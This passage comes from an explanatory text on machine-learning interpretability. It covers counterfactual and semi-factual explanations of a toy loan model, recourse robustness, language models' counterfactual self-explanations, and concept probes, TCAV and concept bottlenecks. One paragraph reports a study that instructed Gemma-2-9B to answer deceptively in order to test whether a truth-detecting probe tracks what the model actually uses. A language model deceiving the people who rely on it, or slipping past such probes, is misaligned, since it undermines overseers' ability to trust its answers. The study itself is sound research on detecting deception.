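| More income only | 44 | 12 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 20 |
| A past approval | 39 | 8 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 23 |

The closest approval is the one with 3 less debt if distance is the sum of changes, and the one with 1.2 more income and 2.4 less debt if distance is measured in a straight line. If the lender considers only real applicants, the closest might be the past approval. All three are true of the model, but the applicant would take different advice from each.

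Both distances treat a thousand of income as equal to a thousand of debt, which is arbitrary. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

$\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of input $k$ from its median. If incomes are spread evenly from 20 to 80 and debts from 0 to 30, the deviations are 15 and 7.5. Raising income by 6 is then a distance of 6/15 = 0.4, and lowering debt by 3 is a distance of 3/7.5 = 0.4, so the two counterfactuals are equally close. If either input varied slightly more, the closest counterfactual would be the one that changes that input. The advice would change because of the other applicants, even though the model and this applicant had stayed the same.

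Wachter and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They looked for changes to the inputs that would give each student an average prediction. One student with an above-average prediction had an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. Plain squared distance changed these to a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. The weighted distance lowered the exam score to 34 and left the grades unchanged. For another student, plain squared distance produced an impossible grade average of −1.6. The weighted distance also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which makes the result easier to communicate.

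### Real cases and constructed ones

The past approval at income 39 and debt 8 is the applicant's nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar real case with the other outcome. The applicant would have to change more to match it than to match the constructed cases near the boundary, but a real person has had that income and debt. A search that changes inputs freely may produce a combination that no one has had.

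Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, tested how often real cases make good counterfactuals. They counted a counterfactual as good if it differed from the original in at most two features. For example, suppose a man is over the alcohol limit after six drinks in an hour. He learns more from a case that differs only in that the drinks took an hour and a half than from one in which the drinker was also a woman who had eaten a full meal. In 20 standard data sets, good counterfactuals usually made up less than 1% of all pairs of cases with different outcomes. Most pairs differed in more than four features.

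They therefore combined the two approaches. Their method looks for an existing pair of cases that have different outcomes but differ in at most two features, then copies those differences to the new case. Suppose the lender refused someone with income 36 and debt 11 but approved someone with income 36 and debt 8. Copying the debt of 8 to the new refused applicant, whose income is 38, gives a score of 22. If the copied values don't change the model's output, the method tries values from other real cases.

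On five data sets, this raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual from about 11% to just under 94%. The 11% is higher than the figure of 1% partly because a case needs only one good partner, and partly because Keane and Smyth treated nearly equal values as equal. They argue that counterfactuals made from real values are more plausible. That seems likely, but real values can still form an unrealistic combination, and Keane and Smyth didn't test the results on users.

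### "Even if" explanations

A semi-factual is a case that differs from the original but gets the same output. The lender might tell the applicant, "Even if your income had been 43, we would still have refused you," since the applicant would then score 19. *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) reviews research on semi-factuals and traces their use in AI to the *a fortiori* arguments of case-based reasoning. The refusal at income 40 and debt 12, which served as a precedent for the applicant, is a semi-factual drawn from a real case.

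One family of methods uses a counterfactual to find semi-factuals. These methods first find the nearest unlike neighbour, then pick the case most similar to it among those with the original outcome. The result tends to lie near the decision boundary, on the applicant's side, and is generally more convincing the more it differs from the original case.

Semi-factuals affect people differently from counterfactuals. Aryal and Keane describe a study by McCloy and Byrne in which people read about Philip, who had an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People who read the counterfactual that another dessert would have prevented the reaction saw his choice as more of a cause. People who read the semi-factual that he would also have reacted to a banana split saw his choice as less of a cause.

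This makes a semi-factual easy to misuse. The applicant who hears that an income of 43 wouldn't have helped may conclude that income hardly matters, although 44 would have been enough. A lender could choose a true semi-factual like this to discourage complaints. Aryal and Keane list avoiding misleading differences among their requirements for a good semi-factual, but they doubt that any current method meets them all.

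### Requirements that conflict

Researchers usually want a counterfactual to be close to the original, change few inputs, describe a plausible case, and suggest changes the person can make. Many also want several counterfactuals, because an applicant who can't reduce their debt might be able to earn more. Wachter and colleagues get them by starting the search from several random points and keeping the different answers.

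These aims conflict even in the loan example. The closest case by straight-line distance changes both inputs, while the one that changes only debt is slightly further away. The past approval is certainly realistic but further away still. Offering more alternatives also helps only up to a point. Keane and Smyth note that a separate counterfactual for every extra $10 of salary would be useless.

Requiring that people be able to make the change has a more serious drawback. A common way to meet this requirement is to lock inputs such as race or gender so that the search can't alter them. In the law school example, Wachter and colleagues allowed race to vary, and the counterfactuals for both black students in their table changed it to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Locking race would have given those students more practical advice but hidden evidence they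 might have used to complain. An applicant who wants to contest a decision therefore needs a different search from one who wants to reapply.

Similar people may also expect similar advice. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) point out that one rejected applicant might need only a small rise in income while a financially similar one is told to make several large changes, which they consider unfair to the second applicant. They also prove that, for a linear classifier with $m$ inputs, adding random noise with a variance of 1 to every input moves the closest counterfactual by an average squared distance of $m - 1$. This distance grows with the number of inputs because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary has no effect.

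They recommend plausible counterfactuals instead of closest ones, and found evidence that these are more stable. Their method adds the condition

$$\hat{p}_{y'}(x') \ge \delta$$

where $\hat{p}_{y'}$ estimates how common cases like $x'$ are among those with the wanted outcome, and $\delta$ is the lowest acceptable value. Stability isn't a sufficient goal, however. As Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) observe in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, a method that gave everyone the same wrong explanation would be perfectly stable.

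### Counterfactuals unconnected to the training data

Some counterfactuals exist only because of a quirk in the model. Suppose that, after training, the model approved applicants in a small region around income 38 and debt 13, although the lender had never approved anyone like that. The search might then return "borrow another thousand" as a change that would get the applicant approved.

*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls such a counterfactual unjustified. A counterfactual is justified if a path connects it to a training case that the model correctly assigns to the same class, and the model's output never changes along that path. A counterfactual in the pocket fails this test because every path from it to a real approval would pass through refusals. The actual loan model has no such pockets, because its approvals form a single region.

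Laugel and colleagues first measured how common unjustified counterfactuals are. Around each test case, they generated many random cases, going out as far as the nearest correctly classified training case with the other outcome. A generated case with that other outcome counted as unjustified if no chain of small steps connected it to training data. Depending on the data set and model, between 29% and 81% of test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The 81% came from a random forest trained on ProPublica's rearrest data, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

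A second experiment tested three search methods on the test cases at greatest risk, those for which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The share of justified results ranged from 63% to 100%. It was lowest on a small data set of flower measurements and at least 94% on the rearrest data. A search can therefore return an unjustified counterfactual, but having many of them nearby doesn't mean it usually will. The risk also depends on the type of model, and logistic regression, for example, can't produce unjustified counterfactuals at all.

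A counterfactual can be connected to the training data but still be far from it. In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel and colleagues divide a counterfactual's distance from the nearest suitable training case by that case's distance from its own nearest neighbour. For one flower, a method searching for the closest counterfactual got an unremarkable score of 0.82. A method searching for the most confident prediction within a certain distance scored 12.98, so its counterfactual was far from any real flower of the predicted class.

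An unjustified counterfactual is still faithful to the model, which does give the other output at that point. A developer looking for faults would want to see it. It is poor advice for an applicant, partly because an output that no training data supports could easily change when the lender retrains the model.

### Advice that outlives the model

Even well-supported advice can become outdated. If the lender raises the pass mark from 20 to 22 while the applicant is paying off 3 of debt, the applicant's new score of 20 is no longer enough. Someone who had matched the past approval, with a score of 23, would still get the loan.

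*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) shows that this is a general problem. In its experiments, updating models after the data had changed could invalidate the advice from leading methods, including those that use causal information. The paper also proves a trade-off between how easy the advice is to follow and how likely it is to remain valid after an update. The closest counterfactual lies right beside the decision boundary, which makes it easy to reach but also means that a small shift in the boundary can invalidate it.

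One response is to search for a counterfactual that still works after the model changes. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) does this, and tests the method on lending and education data that changed because of corrected records, the passage of time or differences between places. *RoCourseNet* (2022) trains against the worst shift in the data that it can find, and reports that over 96% of its counterfactuals remained valid on each of three data sets. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) adds a mathematical guarantee for small changes to the model. The last two methods train the predictor and the counterfactual generator together, so they are not post-hoc and a lender can't apply them to a model it already uses.

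All of this protects applicants only against the kinds of change the researchers anticipated. A lender could offer firmer protection by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if the model changes.

### Language models as subjects and as authors

For a language model that classifies text, a counterfactual is an edited text. A typical search replaces words, such as "terrible" with "great" in a film review, and checks whether the classification changes. Finding the smallest edit that changes the classification is practically impossible because there are so many possible texts.

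Language models can also put counterfactuals into words. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) uses standard software to compute a counterfactual for a decision tree. A small language model then writes three draft explanations of the difference, and a second model merges them. The researchers also require a structured list of the changed features, which they compare with the true changes. This check is useful, but the accompanying text can still give an invented reason even when the list is accurate.

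Asking a model to write counterfactuals for its own decisions is riskier, because no search has checked them. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven models to do this on six data sets. In one example, a model solved a problem about the weight of a parcel and then had to revise the problem so that the correct answer would be 25. The correct answer to its revised version was 22, and the model answered 26. On these mathematics problems, most models reached the target answer less than 10% of the time. They did significantly better when they could still see the earlier conversation, so a fair test has to give the model the revised problem in a new conversation.

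Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured whether the changes were as small as possible. They used prediction tasks with two to four inputs, such as guessing from age and education whether someone earns over $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so they could ask a model about all of them and find the closest counterfactual.

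When the seven models were free to choose any counterfactual, it nearly always changed their prediction, but it often altered the input far more than necessary. To get a house valued above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house allowed, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually altered the input too little to change the prediction. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%.

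Arithmetic errors don't fully explain this, since o3 made no mistakes when tested separately on comparing distances. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B. The traces contained no attempt to work out what the model would predict, and often referred to the predictions as if they came from another system. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

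Larger models may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from two families on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in size was associated with a 12 percentage point increase in how often a model's edit changed its own prediction. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between general ability and success, but their test was harder because it compared each edit with the smallest one that would work.

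Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the prediction less often, so the explanations were more plausible but less faithful. Newer models have since replaced those used in all three studies, so the reported success rates may be out of date. The test is easy to repeat, though, since it takes only one more query in a new conversation.

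### The model, the world and the reason

A counterfactual for the loan applicant can suggest three quite different claims:

- With a debt of 9, the model would have approved you.
- If you pay off 3 of your debt, things will turn out better.
- The lender refused you because your debt was 12.

The first claim is true, and anyone who can query the model can check it. The second claim is about the world. Holmberg and colleagues describe this difference using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: "What if I see?", "What if I do?" and "What if I had done?" A model trained on past cases has learned only associations, which answer the first question. Answering the other two requires a causal model of whatever the predictions are about.

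Changing the debt in the loan formula is an intervention only on the formula. When a person changes one thing in their life, other things often change too. Suppose the applicant takes a second job to reach the recommended income of 44, but has to borrow another thousand for a car to get to work. With a debt of 13, the score is 18, and the lender refuses again. Even an approval wouldn't show that the applicant has become more likely to repay. The pneumonia model is a starker example. "If you had asthma, your predicted risk would be lower" was true of that model, even though asthma didn't protect anyone.

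Wachter and colleagues defended their choice to treat inputs as independent, arguing that an accurate causal model is difficult to build and that some uses don't need one. For example, if the lender recorded a debt of 12 when the applicant really owed 9, the first claim alone shows that the error mattered. Wachter and colleagues accept that a doctor choosing a treatment might need counterfactuals from a causal model.

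The third claim is wrong in a different way. "Your income was 38" is as good a reason for the refusal as "your debt was 12", since changing either would have been enough to get the loan. An input can also matter even if the counterfactual leaves it out. The counterfactuals for the white law students never changed their race, although the same network's predictions for black students depended on it. No counterfactual about the loan decision can reveal the model's hidden unit, because the unit never changes who gets a loan.

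Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that the trouble starts with the question. "Why was I refused?" could concern anything that led to the decision, but a counterfactual only identifies inputs close to the applicant's that the same model would have approved. This helps someone who wants to know what to change. But it takes the model for granted, so it leaves out whether the lender should have used a different model or different data, or left the decision to a person. The applicant may also have good reason to ask why the model subtracts two points for each thousand of debt but adds only one for each thousand of income, and a counterfactual that says to owe 3 thousand less doesn't answer that question.

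## How is a model's inner activity matched to concepts chosen in advance?

Counterfactuals do not reveal the loan model's hidden unit, but anyone who can read the activations can see it switch on and off. It is harder to describe in human terms what the unit responds to. A human concept is a property that people can name and recognise in examples, such as "striped", "noun" or "financially strained". Researchers usually choose a concept before looking for it in a network, then collect inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it. Some methods find candidate concepts without anyone choosing them in advance.

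Concepts can answer questions that feature attributions leave open. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe a picture of a red sports car that a model classifies as "positive". A saliency map would highlight the car's pixels, but the reader wouldn't know whether the model responded to the car, its colour or its sportiness.

### When one name has several meanings

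Suppose one loan officer calls applicants financially strained if their debt is more than a quarter of their income, and another if their debt is above 15. They disagree about the refused applicant, who has an income of 38 and a debt of 12. The model's hidden unit matches neither definition, because it stays off at income 45 and debt 20, which both officers would call strained. "Financially strained" could therefore name any of three different boundaries.

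Marconato and colleagues model a person and a machine that receive the same image, produced by causes such as an object's shape and colour. The machine turns the image into activations, and the person turns it into concepts, which depend on who they are. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", for example, while a patient may never have heard of it. The name of a person's concept can be given to a machine's variable only if the name keeps its meaning.

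To make this precise, they imagine giving the person a knob for each concept and a display of the machine's variables. A variable is aligned with the concept "size" if it meets two conditions:

- While the size knob stays fixed, turning the other knobs doesn't change the variable.
- As the person turns the size knob up, the variable always rises or always falls, at least on average.

The loan model's hidden unit fails the first condition for the officer who compares debt with income. At a debt-to-income ratio of 0.3, the unit is on for an applicant with income 38 and debt 11.4 but off for one with income 50 and debt 15, although the officer would consider both equally strained.

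Alignment concerns only whether the person will understand the label correctly, not whether the model's output depends on the labelled variable. Most difficulties with concept-based explanations involve one of these two questions.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. Researchers run labelled inputs through the finished network, record the activations in one layer, and train the probe on those numbers without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. Their probes have the form

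$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W f^{[\ell]}(x) + b\big)$$

where $f^{[\ell]}(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

Alain and Bengio used probes to predict the same classes as the network. In ResNet-50, which classifies photographs, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. The later layers compute everything from the input, so they can't add information about the photograph. They only put it into a form that a simple classifier can use. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a concept is in a layer, rather than whether the layer contains it.

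Information can also be accessible to a probe without the network having learned it. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose parameters were still random.

### Network dissection

A probe can combine all the units in a layer. Network dissection instead asks whether any single unit matches a concept. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images called Broden, in which people had marked the areas that show nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The method then works as follows:

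1. Run every image through the network and record where in the image each unit is active, and how strongly.
2. For each unit, set a threshold that its activation exceeds only 0.5% of the time, and mark the regions above it.
3. Compare those regions with the regions people labelled for each concept.

The score for unit $k$ and concept $c$ is the area where the two regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover:

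$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the unit's active region in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the labelled region. If a unit is active over 100 pixels, lamps cover 300, and 40 pixels belong to both, the score is 40/360, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of the same size need an overlap of only about 8% to pass it. They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks compare with one another.

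In the last of the five layers tested in a network that recognises places, raters agreed with 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few names for the simple patterns that early units respond to. The method can only assign labels that are in Broden. For example, it labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit many of the same images, but only the second would lead a reader to expect the unit to respond to a picture of window blinds.

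Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units match human concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 such mixtures. The mixtures contain the same information, and a network that undid the mixing in its next step would produce the same outputs. But the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did. Training had therefore produced units that line up with human concepts unusually well. The result also shows that a network could work equally well with far fewer matching units, so a lack of matching units doesn't mean that a concept is absent.

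### TCAV

TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") looks for a concept in a whole layer and then measures how that concept affects the output. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) begin with a set of examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

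They then take photographs of one class, such as zebras, and calculate the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations. Multiplying the gradient by the concept vector gives the rate at which the score changes as the activations move in the "striped" direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f^{[\ell]}(x)\big) \cdot v$$

where $h$ is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

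Suppose the layer has only two units and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). For a photograph with the gradient (−1, 1), the dot product is −1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. The table gives the results for four photographs, both with this vector and with a slightly different one.

| Photograph | Gradient | Product with (0.6, 0.8) | Product with (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
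| C | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| TCAV score | | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |

With the original vector, moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

Any set of pictures produces a vector, so a high score isn't evidence by itself. If all four photographs had the gradient (1, 0), nearly every vector would score either 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random photographs, and test whether the average score differs significantly from 0.5, the score expected from random directions. As Yeh and colleagues describe the test, the concept's scores must differ significantly from those of "concepts" whose examples are random pictures. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the significance test ruled it out.

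### What TCAV found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers. Reassuringly, "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. Other results exposed biases in the data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a racial category was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had been trained with labels for gender or race. With only 30 pictures of each concept, TCAV also found that "arms" mattered more for recognising dumbbells than the other concepts tested.

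One test of TCAV against a known answer used four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were correct to varying degrees. Testing each network without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched this.

They also studied a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, signs that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low score. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm typical of a higher grade also had a high score. This fits the model's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted wanted to reduce the influence of that sign.

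The examples used to build a concept vector determine what it represents, regardless of its name. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. Correlated concepts cause a similar problem because, according to *ICON decomposition* (2026), a concept's score includes contributions from concepts correlated with it. The result for aprons might therefore partly reflect something else common in the example pictures of women, such as hairstyle.

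### Why the scores vary

In the table above, turning the concept vector by about 16 degrees lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.5, because the product for photograph C changes sign. Using a different sample of random pictures can have the same effect. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. But even with many examples, the TCAV score may remain unstable if some products are close to zero, because a tiny change in the vector can then flip their signs. Averaging the scores from several runs gives a more stable result.

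Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the count of positive signs with a smooth function, so a product of 0.2 counts for only slightly more than one of −0.2. This smooths out the jumps around zero, but the vector still depends on other choices. Wenkmann and Garreau cite studies in which the vector for the same concept changed with the layer, the position in the image and the set of example pictures.

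A stable score can also make a concept seem more important than it is, because TCAV measures the direction and consistency of an effect but not whether the effect is large enough to matter. Suppose the lender tests "financially strained" on the loan model's hidden unit. The output falls by 10 points per unit of activation for every applicant, so the TCAV score is 0, meaning the concept always counts against applicants. Yet with a pass mark of 20, the hidden unit never changes a decision.

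### Did the probe do the work?

A probe with enough parameters can learn a task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word a random tag, so that "cat" might have tag 12 wherever it appeared, and trained probes to predict those tags. Nothing in the language model could correspond to random tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

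| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the large one is almost as good at random tags, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because it can more easily identify each word there and look up its usual tag.

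*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using control tasks as one. A control task always gives a word the same tag, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The task therefore rewards pure memorisation and looks little like natural language, which makes the comparison less informative.

### Readable but unused

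Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may not use it. In the loan network, an extra hidden unit could record whether the applicant's income is an even number. A probe would detect that concept with perfect accuracy, but if the unit's weight in the final score were zero, the unit would not affect any loan decision.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept by removing the concept from its activations and observing the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left, repeating this until no linear probe could do noticeably better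 than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removing random directions | Words correct after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
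| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's activations hurt its word predictions far more than removing random directions did, which shows that BERT uses this information. Information about where phrases start was easy to read from the activations, but removing it did no harm. Across the six properties tested, how accurately a probe could read a property had almost no correlation with how much that property mattered for predicting words.

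The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues conclude that these are important too, but removing them meant deleting 738 directions, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage. The result for phrases comes from a test in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. Removing random directions reduced it to 57.5%, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly.

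Other tests alter a concept instead of deleting it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes AlterRep, which moves the activations across a probe's boundary, as if the word had the opposite property. All these tests create activations that may never occur naturally, so they can violate the validity condition that Madsen and colleagues set for testing explanations.

A concept vector can also mix directions that the model uses with ones that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and split its activations into 16,384 directions found by another method. They ranked these directions by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22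 directions were in the top 200 of both rankings.

Removing 16 directions that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that only the probe weighted heavily changed it for 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed it for 1%. Removing the directions that mattered only to the probe mostly changed the probe's reading. On statements not used for the rankings, the first two figures were closer, at 12% and 8.5%. Nearly all the changed answers went from "true" to "false", whether or not the statement was true, so the removals didn't make the model more honest.

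*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar separation in two smaller models. The extent of the separation seems to depend on the model and the concept. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined relations between broader and narrower concepts. In two Llama models, the directions that identified these relations also influenced the models' words relatively strongly. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often readable, but changing it had little effect.

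### Making decisions from concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts and then calculates its output from them alone, which ensures that it uses those concepts. Training one ordinarily requires concept labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) found that probes on finished models recover concepts less accurately than bottleneck models do. In one comparison, the average correlation with the true values was 0.72 for probes and 0.84 for bottleneck models. The paper adds that even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change one concept in the activations without affecting others.

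Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert an existing network instead. They keep its layers up to the last one before the output and learn a vector $c_i$ for each concept, as in TCAV. An image's score for concept $i$ is

$$s_i(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of activations in the last retained layer. A weighted sum of a few concept scores then replaces the network's final step. If the activations are (2, 1) and the "striped" vector is (0.6, 0.8), the score for "striped" is 2. With a weight of 1.5, it adds 3 points to "zebra", and anyone can read this from the model.

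The result is a new model, so its weights explain its own decisions and not necessarily the original network's. It can also be less accurate. On a skin-lesion data set, a new model using eight concepts scored 0.947 on a standard measure of how well it separates malignant from benign cases, close to the original's 0.963. The gap was larger on a second skin data set, 0.736 compared with 0.821, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe that result as a match too. For photographs in 100 categories, accuracy fell from 70% to 52%.

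A hybrid version recovers most of this loss, reaching 68%, by adding a second predictor that uses all the activations. The second predictor bypasses the concepts, so the concept weights no longer account for the whole decision. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it mostly changed the prediction when the concept-based one was wrong, and those may be the cases where someone wants an explanation.

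### Do the concept scores mean what their labels say?

Concept scores can contain information that their names don't suggest, a problem known as leakage. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a model learns to score only a figure's shape and size. If information leaks, a classifier given only those two scores can still predict whether the figure is near the top right or the bottom left.

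In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones, which have no meaning, and trained the final step as usual. With enough random vectors, accuracy approached that of the original network. On photographs in 100 categories, models with named concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random vectors.

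A layer with two units shows why this works. If the activations are (2, 1), their dot products with the random vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1) are 4 and 7. The activations can be calculated from these products and the vectors, so the final step can recover everything the original network used. In large networks, the activations tend to vary in far fewer ways than there are units, so a modest number of random vectors may be enough.

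The same argument applies to Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, which measures how much of a model's accuracy one can recover from its concept scores. A low completeness score shows that the list of concepts is missing something important, but the concepts may be misnamed even when the score is high.

Schmalwasser and colleagues checked the concept scores directly, using artificial images of shapes with known colours and textures. They also replaced the trained final step with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concept scores are right. If each score measures the concept it is named after, the rule should classify images as accurately as the trained step.

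| Source of the concept labels | Concept scores correct | Accuracy with trained final step | Accuracy with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Same kind of images, 25% of labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP, a model that matches images with text | 56% | 99% | 54% |
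| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained final step reached at least 99% every time, even when the concept scores were badly wrong. Good predictions are therefore almost no evidence that a post-hoc bottleneck represents the concepts it is meant to represent.

The table also suggests two causes. First, a vector for "striped" learned from one kind of picture may not work on another, even if everyone agrees on what "striped" means. Second, systematic labelling errors do much more harm than random ones, which largely cancel out in training. If a labelling model labels every picture of water as containing a boat, the "boat" vector will partly represent water. Grounding DINO learned from natural images, so these artificial shapes are probably a harsh test for it, and its labels may work much better on ordinary photographs.

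Grounding DINO scores 85% on individual concepts but only 4% with the fixed rule. This is probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a detector that rarely reports a concept will usually be right about each one but miss those that identify the shape.

Schmalwasser and colleagues check for mismatched images by training a classifier to tell the concept images from the images the model will be used on. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less reliable the concept vectors are likely to be. This measure had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual errors, and it doesn't require concept labels for the new images. Their check for systematic labelling errors, which measures how strongly the errors correlate with the network's activations, is less convincing. It ranked Grounding DINO best of three labelling models, although that model's concept scores did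 worst with the fixed rule.

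## Can concepts be found in a model without naming them first?

Probes and TCAV can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. Discovery methods search a network's activations for recurring patterns, which a person or another model then names. In the loan model, such a method could find the hidden unit before anyone had suggested the words "financially strained". It would return something like "pattern 1", along with the applicants who activate it.

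Naming then becomes a separate step with its own errors. A real pattern may get the wrong name, or a pattern that the network doesn't use may get a convincing one. Readers may also see a theme in a few examples that the rest don't share.

### Patterns in parts of images

ACE, a method from 2019, cuts photographs of one class into segments, runs each segment through the network, and clusters those with similar activations. For zebras, one cluster might consist mostly of stripes and another mostly of grass. ACE then uses TCAV to score how much each cluster matters. CRAFT, from 2023, takes small crops of the images and treats each as a mixture of patterns instead of assigning it to a single cluster.

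CRAFT does this by factorisation, which Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, write as

$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

Each row of $A$ contains the activations for one image or part of an image. Each column of $W$ is a direction in the activations, and $U$ contains the amount of each direction in each row of $A$. No number in $U$ or $W$ can be negative, so the directions never cancel each other out.

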